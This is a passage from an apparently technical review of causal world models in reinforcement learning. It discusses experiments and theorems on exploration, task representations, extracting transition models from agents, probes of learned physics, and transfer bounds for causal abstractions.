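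This is good evidence that the graph was not responsible for the accuracy of these models, but the graph had little chance to improve accuracy in this experiment. In Two-Door, the weights left 21 or 22 of the 29 inputs open at every level of $\sigma$. A single weight per input also cannot express that a door's state affects the door's next state but not an agent's next position. A model with a separate set of inputs for each predicted variable, as Tomar and colleagues propose, might benefit more from the graph.

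Some other results do show that the graph has an effect. Corrupting it multiplied the median error by between 1.16 and 17.9, depending on the setting. In a stretched version of the Two-Door room, ICWM's error was 0.53 times that of AWM with partial observation, but the graph made predictions worse with full observation.

It is also unclear whether the random actions removed any confounding. With full observation, the next state in the simulators depends only on the recorded state, the actions and independent noise. Intent then affects the next state only through the actions, so a network that receives the state and all the actions has no hidden common cause to correct for. The benefit of a higher $\sigma$ probably comes from wider coverage of states and actions. An experiment on confounding would need an unobserved variable that influences both the agents and the outcome, such as the wind.

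More randomness did not always reduce error. It did on the adversarial policy, where errors fell as $\sigma$ rose in all three settings. In another test, Ghosh placed one agent at its goal and the other in each reachable location in turn, and let both act at random. The table gives ICWM's average error with full observation and the smaller training sets. Errors can be compared only within a column.

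| $\sigma$ in training | Two-Door | Give-way | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 19.9 | 0.045 |
| 0.50 | 0.116 | 13.6 | 0.012 |
| 0.99 | 0.050 | 28.4 | 0.006 |

In Give-way, the model trained almost entirely on random actions did worst. Its error inside the side bay was 49 times its error elsewhere. Ghosh acknowledges that random actions can disrupt the cooperation the model needs to observe, and suggests choosing interventions more selectively.

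### Does exploration make transfer worse?

Ghosh also ran the frozen models in altered rooms and divided each model's error there by its error in the original room. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts equally well in both rooms. For Two-Door rooms that were rotated, mirrored or stretched, the median ratio rose from 1.9 at $\sigma = 0.01$ to 5.3 at $\sigma = 0.99$. In another version, the room looked the same but an agent that walked into a wall reappeared at the opposite wall, and the ratio stayed near 1.0 at every $\sigma$.

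In Ghosh's interpretation, exploration widens coverage only within the training room's geometry and ties the model more closely to that room. On this view, the result for the room with connected walls shows that unfamiliar coordinates cause the errors and that the learned dynamics themselves are not fragile.

The rising ratio is weak evidence that a model trained with more exploration predicts worse in the rearranged rooms, because the ratio's denominator, the error in the original room, also changes with $\sigma$. According to the table, ICWM's error in the original Two-Door room fell from 1.04 to 0.050 as $\sigma$ rose. Multiplying these errors by the median ratios gives rough errors in the rearranged rooms of 2.0 and 0.27, a drop by a factor of about seven. However, the median ratios pool several models. ICWM's own mean ratio at $\sigma = 0.99$ was 61, which implies an error of about 3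 and therefore no improvement.

The result with the connected walls also has a simpler explanation. A frozen model makes the same prediction for the same state and action even after the rule changes, so it must be wrong whenever an agent walks through a wall. In a room of four by four cells, an agent with seven equally likely actions and a random position and direction would do this on about one step in 28. The old rule still holds on all other steps. A ratio near 1 therefore mainly shows that the altered rule rarely mattered in the test, not that the model's dynamics would stay accurate after a change that affected most steps.

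A third experiment suggests that exploration can help even in new space. Ghosh widened the side bay in Give-way fivefold, which opened up locations that no agent could have reached in training. At $\sigma = 0.01$, ICWM's median error was 443 in these new locations and 12 in the familiar ones. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the two errors were about equal, and at $\sigma = 0.99$ the error was two to three times higher in the new locations. The error in the original layout changed much less than the ratio between the two errors did, so exploration seems to have reduced the absolute error in the new space as well.

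The figures for a Two-Door room with the door states swapped are contradictory, so that case cannot settle the question. The main text gives ratios near 1, while the appendix describes dynamics errors two to six times as large as in the original room at $\sigma = 0.01$.

### Identifying the task without relying on the behaviour

Actions cannot be randomized when the recordings already exist. A model may then have to infer the task from a short recording, and the behaviour in the recording can mislead it. Suppose the person with the heavy sled always pushed hard and the person with the light sled always gently. An encoder could learn to identify the sled from the strength of the pushes, and would then mistake the heavy sled for the light one when a new agent pushes it gently.

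Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning*, try to prevent this with a method called MetaSTAR. They divide a recording $X$ into the part that the behaviour largely determines, $X_b = (s, a)$, and the part that the task determines in response, $X_t = (r, s')$, where $r$ is the reward. The information that a task representation $Z$ contains about the recording then splits into two terms:

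$$I(Z; X) = I(Z; X_t \mid X_b) + I(Z; X_b).$$

The paper defines a behaviour-invariant representation as one with a high first term and a low second term. In the sled example, the mass can be inferred from the push and the resulting velocity, whether the push is hard or gentle. The strength of the push by itself belongs to the second term.

MetaSTAR trains a transformer to predict the next latent state from past latent states and actions. The latent states also encode rewards, so the prediction covers how rewards differ between tasks. The network computes a task vector from the same history. A contrastive loss pulls together vectors from recordings of the same task and pushes apart those from different tasks.

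This training probably does not guarantee the invariance in the definition. The prediction losses use the transformer's running summary of the history, so they shape the task vector only indirectly, through shared weights. The contrastive loss discourages the vector from depending on behaviour that varies within a task. But if behaviour differs consistently between tasks, as with the two sleds, training can easily separate the vectors by the strength of the push. The method should therefore work best when each task has recordings from several policies.

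Qian and colleagues report that MetaSTAR outperformed earlier methods and was more stable, including on tasks outside the training distribution and tasks with sparse rewards. Because the agent also trained on trajectories imagined by the model, with a penalty on the estimated value of actions the recordings do not support, better overall performance is only indirect evidence that the task representation does not depend on behaviour. A more direct test would be to record the same task under a new policy and check whether the task vector stays the same.

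## What success on many tasks shows about the model inside

MetaSTAR's good results on many tasks were only indirect evidence of what its task representation contains. The question of what success shows about the model inside also arises for any other agent or transition model that succeeds on many tasks without a causal graph. Theorems from 2024 and 2025 show that success on a large enough range of tasks determines a model of the environment. But tests of trained networks have found accurate predictors that lack important parts of such a model.

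### Adapting to known shifts

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that observes some variables in its environment and then makes a single decision. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible decision rule. When the environment shifts, the agent knows what has changed and must keep its regret low without retraining.

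Each basic shift replaces the value $v$ of a variable with $f(v)$, where $f$ does not depend on the other variables. For example, a shift can fix a variable at a constant, add 2 to it, or swap yes and no. The agent must also handle mixtures, in which each of several basic shifts happens with a known probability.

The main theorem is that optimal decisions under all these shifts determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. It assumes that:

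- the environment's variables have finitely many values and include all common causes, although the agent may observe only some of them;
- no single decision rule is optimal for every distribution of the variables;
- the decision does not influence any of the variables that affect the utility;
- the environment is not a finely tuned exception, such as one where a variable changes only the spread of another and the utility depends only on the average.

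The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the idea by induction. To keep its utility high under disturbances, an agent must account for how the direct causes of that utility affect it. It must do the same for the causes of those causes, and so on.

Low regret under known shifts is a stronger requirement than invariance. Suppose the agent's decision is a prediction of the sled's next velocity from the push and the flag reading, with $c = 1$. Mounting the flag the wrong way round replaces $G$ with $-G$, which is one of the basic shifts. An agent that knows about the change can switch from $F + \tfrac12 G$ to $F - \tfrac12 G$ and keep its error at 0.5. The invariant rule, $F$ alone, has an error of 1 in both cases, so its regret is 0.5. To achieve low regret, the agent therefore needs information about how the wind affects the flag, which an invariant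 predictor can ignore.

### Reconstructing the graph from decisions

The proof is a procedure for working out the causal model from the agent's decisions, given the utility function and a list of the variables.

Suppose an organiser must decide whether to hold a sled race. Racing is worth 1 on a clear course and −1 on a snow-covered one, and cancelling is worth 0. The course is clear with probability 0.3 in calm weather and 0.8 in wind. We want to infer these probabilities from the organiser's decisions alone.

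Consider a mixture of two interventions. With probability $q$ we make the weather calm, and otherwise we sweep the course clear. The expected value of racing is

$$q(0.3 - 0.7) + (1-q) = 1 - 1.4q.$$

An optimal organiser races if $q$ is below $q^* = 0.71$ and cancels if it is above. From this switching point, we can calculate the value of racing in calm weather as $1 - 1/q^* = -0.4$, so the course is clear with probability 0.3. For windy weather, we mix in a covered course instead, and the switch at $q = 0.625$ gives a probability of 0.8.

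Since intervening on the wind changes the snow, there is an arrow from wind to snow. If the same method gives a 0.55 probability of snow when we leave the weather alone, the wind must blow half the time. Although the utility depends only on the snow, we can also infer from the decisions how often the wind blows and how it affects the snow.

If imperfect decisions may lose the organiser up to 0.1, the switch in the first mixture can come anywhere between 0.64 and 0.79. Our estimate then lies between 0.22 and 0.36 for calm weather and between 0.73 and 0.89 for windy weather. These ranges do not overlap, so the arrow is still certain. It would be uncertain if wind raised the probability only from 0.30 to 0.35.

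Richens and Everitt prove that when the regret is small, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows linearly with it. The reconstructed graph contains no false arrows but may omit weak ones. Conversely, they prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under the shifts.

They tried the procedure on 1,000 random environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables and an arrow between them. Even when the agent's regret could reach 30 per cent of the difference in utility between its two options, the procedure found the arrow's direction in about 90 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

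The theorem limits what training can achieve, though it does not provide a method for training such an agent. If the training data do not determine the direction of an arrow, no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret under all the shifts. For example, the joint distribution of a label and its features is generally compatible with either causing the other. Unlabelled features from a setting with a different label distribution can show which is the cause, because the feature distribution changes only if the label is the cause. An agent that is robust to all the shifts therefore needs informative environments or extra assumptions, as ICP and IRM do.

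### Actions that change the environment

The assumption that decisions do not influence the environment suits classification but rules out most control problems, including nearly every use of a transition model. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) drop this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They prove that agents that adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model even when their actions change the environment, as when an industrial robot moves through a plant and transforms products.

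Ceriscioli and Mohan also give an algorithm that extracts causal knowledge from optimal policies and can use existing causal knowledge. They demonstrate it with single agents and with several agents acting together. The extension makes the result relevant to robots and planners, but the result still requires an agent to cope with shifts in the environment, not just succeed at many different goals in an unchanged one.

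### New goals instead of new environments

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study what follows from an agent's success with many goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can reach every state from any other.

A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of depth at most $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance.

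The agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P = P(s' \mid s, a)$, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 51 give a bound of about 0.11. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has the same bound at a depth of 451. Even an unreliable agent must therefore encode accurate probabilities if it retains some competence at very long tasks. Rare transitions are an exception. If $P = 0.001$, the first agent's bound is 0.007, almost seven times the probability.

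To extract the probabilities, one gives the agent goals that force it to reveal which of two outcomes is more likely. Suppose a push moves the sled from marker A to marker B with probability 0.7. The agent must return to A and push ten times, and it can choose between two ways of succeeding:

- begin by pushing, and then reach B in at most $k$ of the ten trials;
- begin by waiting, and then reach B in more than $k$ of them.

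The agent's first action shows which option it chose. With $k = 6$, the two options succeed with probabilities 0.35 and 0.65, so the best agent waits. With $k = 7$, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so it pushes. The switch happens at $k = 7$, and the estimate is half a trial lower, 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 trials, the estimate would be 0.695. A failure rate of 0.1 doesn't change the ten-trial result, because the wrong choice would reduce the chance of success by more than a tenth of its best value.

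An agent that pursues only goals one step ahead doesn't need to encode any of this. To reach B at the next step, it has to choose the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need to know how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such an agent may give no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

Their experiment used a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on random behaviour and then applied a simplified extraction procedure, which received only the agents' choices. The table gives the average error of the extracted probabilities:

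| Maximum goal depth setting | 500 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound for them. The procedure worked anyway, which suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice. After 500 steps, an agent had taken each action in each state only about five times, so it had learned little, and deeper goals could not improve the extracted model much.

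However, these agents planned with an explicit model they had learned, so the experiment tests the extraction procedure and gives no evidence about networks that learn a policy directly.

### What the extracted model leaves out

Transition probabilities under actions are not a full causal model. If one state variable affects another within a time step, the probabilities are generally compatible with an arrow in either direction. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If there are no arrows within a time step, one could use the extracted model to find the arrows from one step to the next, apart from weak ones, because the conditional independence tests of Wang, Xiao and colleagues require only the transition probabilities and data that cover the states.

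Even then, the extracted model can contain spurious features. Suppose each gust of wind is independent of the last, and we round the sled's velocity and flag reading to finitely many values. These two variables satisfy the theorem's assumptions, although the wind is hidden. An agent that can reach many velocities as reliably as possible has to use the flag, so the extracted model will give the flag a weight of about 1/2. This model is accurate for every push and every goal on that lake, but it becomes wrong when somebody turns the flag by hand.

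Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. A very large table of goals and actions could contain the same information without any calculation that resembles prediction.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

Most transition models have been shown only to predict the next observation well on average. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such a model has also learned the true state of the system. Its method, the inductive bias probe, examines how a pretrained model extrapolates from a small amount of new data.

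They fine-tune the model many times, each time on a small data set $D$ whose outputs depend only on the true state. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state behind input $x$, and let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the fine-tuned model's prediction. For yes-or-no outputs and finitely many states, the probe gives two numbers:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) \neq \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

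R-IB is high if the model treats inputs with the same state alike. In the board game Othello, for example, the model should make the same prediction for two move sequences that lead to the same board. D-IB is high if the model distinguishes between different states. Both metrics are necessary because a model that always outputs "yes" has an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0.

For continuous quantities, Vafa and colleagues measure how well the model's prediction for one input can be inferred from its prediction for another across all the small data sets. They compare the result with the same measure for an ideal learner that receives the true state.

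In the main experiment, a transformer learned to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems accurately, even for systems that were not in its training data. But the probe showed that the transformer had little tendency to extrapolate from the planets' true states. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, its predictions were poor. A search for a formula that described these predictions found nonsensical laws, which differed between samples of solar systems.

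Newton's law of gravity and Kepler's rule that planets move in ellipses were both invariant across all the solar systems in the training data, but only Newton's law would still hold if a rocket engine pushed one of the planets. Good predictions on such data therefore don't show which of the two a network has learned.

The force test is harder than it may seem because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the path of a light planet around a heavy sun hardly depends on that mass. The network may therefore have had little information about the size of the force, though it had enough to learn the direction.

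Othello does not have this problem, because the moves determine the board exactly. Networks trained on Othello also had only a weak tendency to extrapolate from the true state. They relied more on the set of legal next moves, which their training had required them to predict. Networks that did better on the probe also did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depended on the state.

### Which physical properties a network learns

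Such gaps depend partly on what a model has to predict. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PokeWorld, a simulator in which a robot finger pushes an object. The object's mass, drag and stiffness vary between episodes, but its appearance does not. Drag determines how quickly a sliding object slows, while stiffness mainly affects the force on contact.

They trained small models of the JEPA type, which predict the features of future observations, on 4,000 episodes. They then tried to estimate each hidden property from the frozen features by linear regression. The table gives the share of variance explained ($R^2$) for short recordings in which the finger touches the object:

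| Inputs | Targets besides future features | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | none | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | none | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | touch | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | finger motion, touch | 0.12 | 0.50 |

A network trained directly to estimate the properties from the inputs in the last row reached 0.41 for drag and 0.78 for stiffness, so the recordings contained more information about them than the regression recovered from the features.

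Stiffness became readable from the model when it had to predict touch, but not when it only received touch data as input. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the squared error in the loss, under which the best prediction is an average. Knowing a property therefore lowers the error only if the property changes the average of something the model has to predict, and stiffness hardly changes how the object moves in the images.

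The prediction horizon matters for the same reason, since velocity has little effect on the next frame but a large effect on the sixteenth. When the models also had to predict 4 and 16 steps ahead, the $R^2$ for velocity rose from 0.30 to 0.64. Giving a model three next-step predictors with the same total weight raised the $R^2$ only to 0.39.

Recordings from a real robot gave a similar result. A network that received force measurements but only had to predict image-based features lost the readable force information during training, with an $R^2$ of −0.16. When it also had to predict force, the $R^2$ was 0.88. But the same network had scored 0.91 before training, because the measurements passed through its random weights mostly intact, so a high score is not evidence that a network has learned anything about force.

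### Readable properties and predicted effects

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the hidden properties affected the models' predictions in the right way. When an object slid freely, one model's predicted distance fell with increasing drag at 1.04 times the true rate, although drag was only partly readable from the model's features. A second model had extra training targets designed to make the properties readable. Drag was almost perfectly readable from its features, but the model predicted that objects with more drag would slide farther.

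The results for mass were similar. The extra targets raised the $R^2$ for mass from 0.10 to 0.48. But when Tan and colleagues compared predictions with and without a push, the predicted effect of the push still depended on mass only 23 per cent as strongly as the true effect did, up from 5 per cent. The error in the predicted effect did not fall.

Much of the problem lay in how the researchers had trained the final predictor. They froze the features and trained new predictors either on future features or directly on the difference between the outcomes of two actions. Training on the difference reduced the error from 0.34 to 0.19, where 1 is the error of predicting no effect. This may be a useful way to train transition models, because the effect of an action matters more for planning than the accuracy of the whole predicted state. However, the tests covered only three properties in a two-dimensional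 world, and larger models may learn more without this change.

### Representations shared between tasks

Training on several tasks can make separately trained networks more alike. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) trained transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities. The seven tasks included giving the distance between two cities and deciding whether two line segments cross. The networks received only an arbitrary number for each city, not its coordinates.

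Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently. Park compared these arrangements with a similarity measure called CKA, which is 1 if two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and scale. Among networks with no task in common, the average similarity rose when each had trained on two or three tasks and levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers examined. The main directions of variation in a network trained on all seven tasks resembled a map of the world. This fits the low-degree theorem, in which many tasks together favour the hidden variables.

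But a shared map did not ensure that the network could use new information in every task. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the seven-task network on questions about them, mixed with old data and a few examples of the other tasks. Learning the new cities through questions about angles improved answers on all the tasks, while learning them through distances helped only with distances. When the fine-tuning covered several tasks, the results were worse if certain tasks were among them.

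If the network had used one set of coordinates for every task, learning a city's position through one task should have been enough for the others. Similar representations are therefore weak evidence of a common mechanism. The cities also never move, so the experiment concerns the state a transition model might use, not the transitions themselves.

### Why low error is a weaker premise than low regret

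The theorems and these tests are compatible because they concern different kinds of success. A transition model with no error for any state or action would be the true transition law. Training only makes the error small on average over the states and actions in the data, whereas the theorems require an agent to do well on every goal or under every shift in a large set, including those where a rare event decides the outcome.

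Suppose a button opens a door, and somebody presses it in one step out of a thousand. A model that always predicts a closed door is right 99.9 per cent of the time. An agent that plans with this model fails whenever its goal is to open the door, so it does not satisfy the premise of either theorem.

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, found a comparable omission in a trained network. Each episode had its own hidden coefficient, which the network could in principle have inferred from the sequence. Tracking the coefficient would have reduced the training loss by only about 0.3 per cent, and Vakalis could not recover it from the network's features. When Vakalis added the coefficient as a prediction target, with the same data and training time, the network learned it. Vakalis describes this analysis as exploratory.

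A more controlled test used a system with four hidden coordinates and varied the number of independent targets, which were different linear combinations of those coordinates. With one to four independent targets, the trained model's features contained exactly as many coordinates as there were targets. Ten tasks that all depend on the same combination would add at most one coordinate. This helps explain why the theorems need such varied goals and shifts.

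### What counts as evidence

A network can encode a property without using it correctly, so regression on its features is not enough to show implicit causal structure. An accurate graph is not enough either, since it did not explain the accuracy of the predictions in Ghosh's experiments. Stable predictions on new robots are also weak evidence if the predictions are compared with the model's own features, as with A-JEPA.

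A better test, which follows from Rezende and colleagues' definition of causal correctness, is to apply an intervention in the world or a simulator and compare the result with the model's prediction.

A still stricter test is whether the model can correctly answer counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened in the same episode if one thing had been different. Suppose the wind $h$ is as likely to blow forwards as backwards. The laws $V' = F + h$ and $V' = F + \mathrm{sign}(F)\,h$ then give the same distribution of velocities for every push. But if a push of 1 produced a velocity of 1.5, a push of −1 in the same gust would have produced −0.5 under the first law and −1.5 under the second. Transition probabilities therefore can't distinguish between these laws. A planner that only chooses future pushes doesn't need to distinguish between them, unless it can learn about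 the gust before acting.

Ness, Cannizzaro and colleagues (2026), in *Multiverse Mechanica*, use counterfactuals to define what it means for a model to learn a rule of a video game. In their example, a warrior with a shield may block an attack. Let $S$ stand for having a shield, $B$ for a successful block and $D$ for damage. Part of the shield rule is then

$$P(D_{B=1} = 0,\ D_{B=0} = 1 \mid S = 1) \geq \epsilon,$$

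where $D_{B=1}$ is the damage if the block succeeds, $D_{B=0}$ is the damage if it fails, and $\epsilon$ is some positive number. Both outcomes refer to the same fight, so the condition covers more than the separate frequencies of damage with and without a block.

In the real world, nobody can observe the same situation both with and without an intervention, but a game can start twice from the same random seed. Ness and colleagues built a combat game that produces pairs of clips this way, identical except for what the intervention affects. The game also comes with the true causal graphs of its rules.

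They then fine-tuned an image generator on matching frames from these pairs. The generator turns random noise into a picture, guided by a description of the game state. During training, they also ran this process backwards from both pictures in a pair and added a loss that penalises differences in the recovered noise. This is meant to make the noise represent everything the two fights have in common.

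The full method reduced the difference in recovered noise to 0.092, from 0.793 with ordinary fine-tuning. The added loss directly minimises this difference, so the reduction is not independent evidence that the generator learned the rules. A comparison with the game's own counterfactual pictures is more informative, and the full method did worse on it, with a similarity score of 0.196 against 0.358 for ordinary fine-tuning (1 means identical). The experiment used single frames rather than whole clips, so it did not test whether a model can predict how a fight unfolds.

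## Conditions for transfer to a new task

A transition model with the right mechanisms can still fail on a new task. A new camera may cause errors in its encoder. A new goal may take the agent to unfamiliar states, or depend on a variable that the encoder has dropped. A new surface may change the mechanisms. A little data from the new task fixes some of these problems, while others require a different encoder.

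### New appearance

If only the appearance changes, the old transition law still holds, but the encoder has to map the new observations to the old states. Zhang and colleagues note in their work on block MDPs that this can be arbitrarily difficult when the new observations have nothing in common with the old ones. Suppose a model has learned from camera images and the new task provides only sonar echoes. Two encoders may agree on every training image, yet one reads the echoes correctly and the other swaps left and right, so the training data give no basis for choosing between them.

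Transfer is more realistic when the observations overlap in a structured way. For example, each observation may list the true state variables followed by noise variables. An encoder that ignores the noise variables then works regardless of their values.

Overlap can also break the block condition. For example, if the new camera shows a mirror image, the same picture can come from a sled on the left with one camera and on the right with the other. If these positions are worth 0 and 1 to the agent, and both cameras are equally common, any value it assigns to the picture has an average error of at least 1/2.

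A short recording from the new task can resolve such ambiguities without any labelled states. If pushes to the right make the encoded sled move left, the encoder has swapped the directions. One can freeze the transition model and retrain the encoder until the model's predictions match the encoded states. Varied pushes prevent the encoder from mapping every image to the same point. But the method assumes that the dynamics have not changed. A mirrored camera and a motor with crossed wires produce the same recordings, and only a direct measurement of the sled's position would distinguish them.

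### New states

A new goal usually takes the agent to different states, even when the dynamics are the same. Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting error in terms of how far these states are from the training states. Let $f$ be the true dynamics of the abstract state under a fixed policy, and $\hat f$ the learned model. Assume that under both, moving the current state by a distance $d$ moves the next state by at most $Ld$.

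Now pair each state $z$ in the new task with some training state $w$. The error at $z$ is at most the sum of three terms:

$$\lVert \hat f(z) - f(z)\rVert \leq \lVert \hat f(z) - \hat f(w)\rVert + \lVert \hat f(w) - f(w)\rVert + \lVert f(w) - f(z)\rVert.$$

The middle term is the training error, at most $\delta$. Smoothness limits each of the other two to $L\lVert z-w\rVert$. If we choose the pairing with the smallest average distance, that average is the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between the two distributions of abstract states. Averaging over the new task gives

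$$\text{new error} \leq \delta + 2L\,W_1.$$

In the theorem, $\delta$ is the largest expected error at any training state. The pairing uses the training states in the same proportions as the data, so the argument also works with the average training error, which is much easier to measure. The theorem assumes the smoothness condition only for the true dynamics, but the proof also requires it for the learned model.

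A sled that glides freely has a next speed equal to its current speed, and $L = 1$. The training speeds are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the learned rule is $\hat f(z) = 0.9z + 0.1$, with an average training error of 0.025. If the new task uses speeds between 0.6 and 1.6, $W_1$ is 0.1 and the bound is 0.225. If it uses speeds between 2.5 and 3.5, $W_1$ is 2 and the bound is 4.025.

The average error at the higher speeds is only 0.2. The bound is loose because it allows for a learned rule that moves in the opposite direction from the true law beyond the training data. If the error changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the same argument gives the bound $\delta + K\,W_1$. Here $K$ is 0.1, and the bound falls to 0.225. A model with the right mechanism has a small $K$ everywhere, which is a good reason to hope that causal models extrapolate. But the training data do not determine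 $K$ outside the training range.

Changes in features that the encoder drops, such as wallpaper, do not add to $W_1$. But the theorem also leaves out actions, because the policy is fixed. For a planner, the distance should be between distributions of state-action pairs. Otherwise a model trained on one policy could have a $W_1$ of zero and still mispredict the effect of every action not seen in training.

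A small bound is also not evidence that the abstraction is useful, because an encoder that maps every input to the same point makes the bound zero.

### From one-step errors to long-term value

The second bound of Zhang and colleagues includes the reward, so it does penalise an empty abstraction. It concerns the total future reward under a policy, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Let $J_R$ be the largest error in the predicted reward and $J_D$ the largest Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next abstract state.

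If $E$ is the largest error in the predicted value, the immediate reward contributes at most $J_R$ to it. The wrong next state contributes at most $L_V J_D$, where $L_V$ limits how steeply the value changes with the state. The value at the correct next state may be wrong by up to $E$ again. The last two contributions arise one step later, so

$$E \leq J_R + \gamma(L_V J_D + E), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad E \leq \frac{J_R + \gamma L_V J_D}{1-\gamma}.$$

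Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $J_R$ is 0.01 and $J_D$ is 0.05. The table gives the bound for a value function with slope 1 and for one with slope $1/(1-\gamma)$. The steeper slope arises when a shift in the state is permanent and changes every later reward by the same amount.

| Discount factor | Bound, $L_V = 1$ | Bound, $L_V = 1/(1-\gamma)$ | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 2 |
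| 0.9 | 0.55 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 5.95 | 496 | 100 |

With the gentler slope, the bound grows almost in proportion to the largest possible value, so the relative error hardly changes. The bound for the steeper slope is useless at a discount factor of 0.99. Planning far ahead with a slightly wrong model is therefore much safer in systems where small disturbances fade, such as a sled that friction soon brings to rest.

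A planner that picks the best policy according to the model loses at most twice the bound, provided the bound holds for both that policy and the truly best one.

Zhang and colleagues argue that $J_R$ and $J_D$ depend on the total number of samples from all environments, not on the number of environments, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. I think this is too optimistic. More samples reduce the average error on similar data, but $J_R$ and $J_D$ are the largest errors on any observation, including those in the new task. If a spurious feature looks reliable in every training environment, collecting more samples from those environments won't reveal the error.

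### New goal

A new goal can also require information that the old one did not. Suppose a new task gives a reward of 1 for pushing the sled in the direction that the flag points, and 0 otherwise. An agent that can read the flag always gets 1. If its encoder has dropped the flag, it gets 1/2 on average, however well it predicts the velocity. Keeping the flag in the encoder and excluding it only from the velocity predictor would have been safer.

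An abstraction that keeps only the ancestors of one reward has this weakness. Causal dynamics learning (CDL), the method of Wang, Xiao and colleagues, instead derives an abstraction from the dynamics alone. It sorts the state variables into three groups:

- controllable variables, which the action affects directly or through other variables;
- action-relevant variables, which the action cannot affect but which influence controllable ones, such as an obstacle that blocks a door;
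- action-irrelevant variables, such as a clock on the wall.

CDL keeps the first two groups. To test for an arrow, it compares predictions made with and without an input. Training a separate network for every pair of variables would take a lot of computation, so CDL trains one network per predicted variable. The network turns each input into a list of features and takes the largest value at each position across the lists. Setting an input's features to minus infinity removes that input, because its features can then never be the largest. The same network can therefore predict from the whole state, from the state without one variable, or from the estimated parents alone.

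An exploring agent collects data for the harder problems. It earns a reward wherever the prediction from the whole state is more accurate than the prediction from the estimated parents, because the graph is probably missing an arrow there.

In a simulated system of ten objects that change one another's colours, CDL classified 99 to 100 per cent of the possible arrows correctly. For a robot arm with blocks on a table, it classified 90 per cent correctly, compared with 84 per cent for a method that penalises the number of inputs. The 90 per cent overstates how well CDL recovered the arrows, because most of the 552 possible arrows are absent. CDL found only 61 per cent of the true arrows, although 98 per cent of those it drew were correct. Many of the arrows it missed involved blocks that the arm rarely touched.

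Such omissions matter when the goal changes, because the new goal may depend on the omitted contacts. *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024) addresses the underlying problem by defining the true graph using only independences that hold under every policy and every distribution of states. Data from a single policy cannot establish that an independence holds this generally.

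Wang, Xiao and colleagues then froze the dynamics model and trained only a new reward predictor for each goal, such as lifting a block or stacking it on another. CDL generally needed less experience than the dense models, and its policies performed best in unseen states, which the researchers created by moving markers or objects to new positions. They also tested the predictions for the other variables in these states. These tests show that CDL can ignore irrelevant inputs, but give little evidence that it extrapolates a true mechanism to new values of its causes. In another simulator, any object could block any other, so the true graph was dense and CDL had no advantage.

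The sled example shows two limits of the method. If the state includes the wind, the flag is action-irrelevant because it neither responds to the push nor affects the sled. CDL therefore drops the flag, and the task scored on it fails. If the wind is hidden, the flag improves the prediction of velocity. With $c = 1$, the dependency measure is $\tfrac12\ln 2 = 0.35$, far above the thresholds of 0.01 to 0.02 used in the experiments, so CDL would keep the flag but wrongly treat it as a cause of the velocity.

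*Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more practical example of the first problem. A car cannot change a traffic light, so CDL drops the light and the car cannot learn to obey it. The paper's method, causal bisimulation modelling (CBM), shares one causal dynamics model between tasks and learns a small reward model for each. It tests which variables affect the new reward, then adds all their ancestors from the shared graph. A new goal requires new reward data, but the dynamics model can stay the same.

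CBM also leaves out controllable variables that the task doesn't need, whereas CDL keeps them all. In tests on picking up and stacking blocks, the researchers replaced the irrelevant variables with random noise. CBM's success rate stayed similar, while CDL did worse because its abstraction still contained some of these variables.

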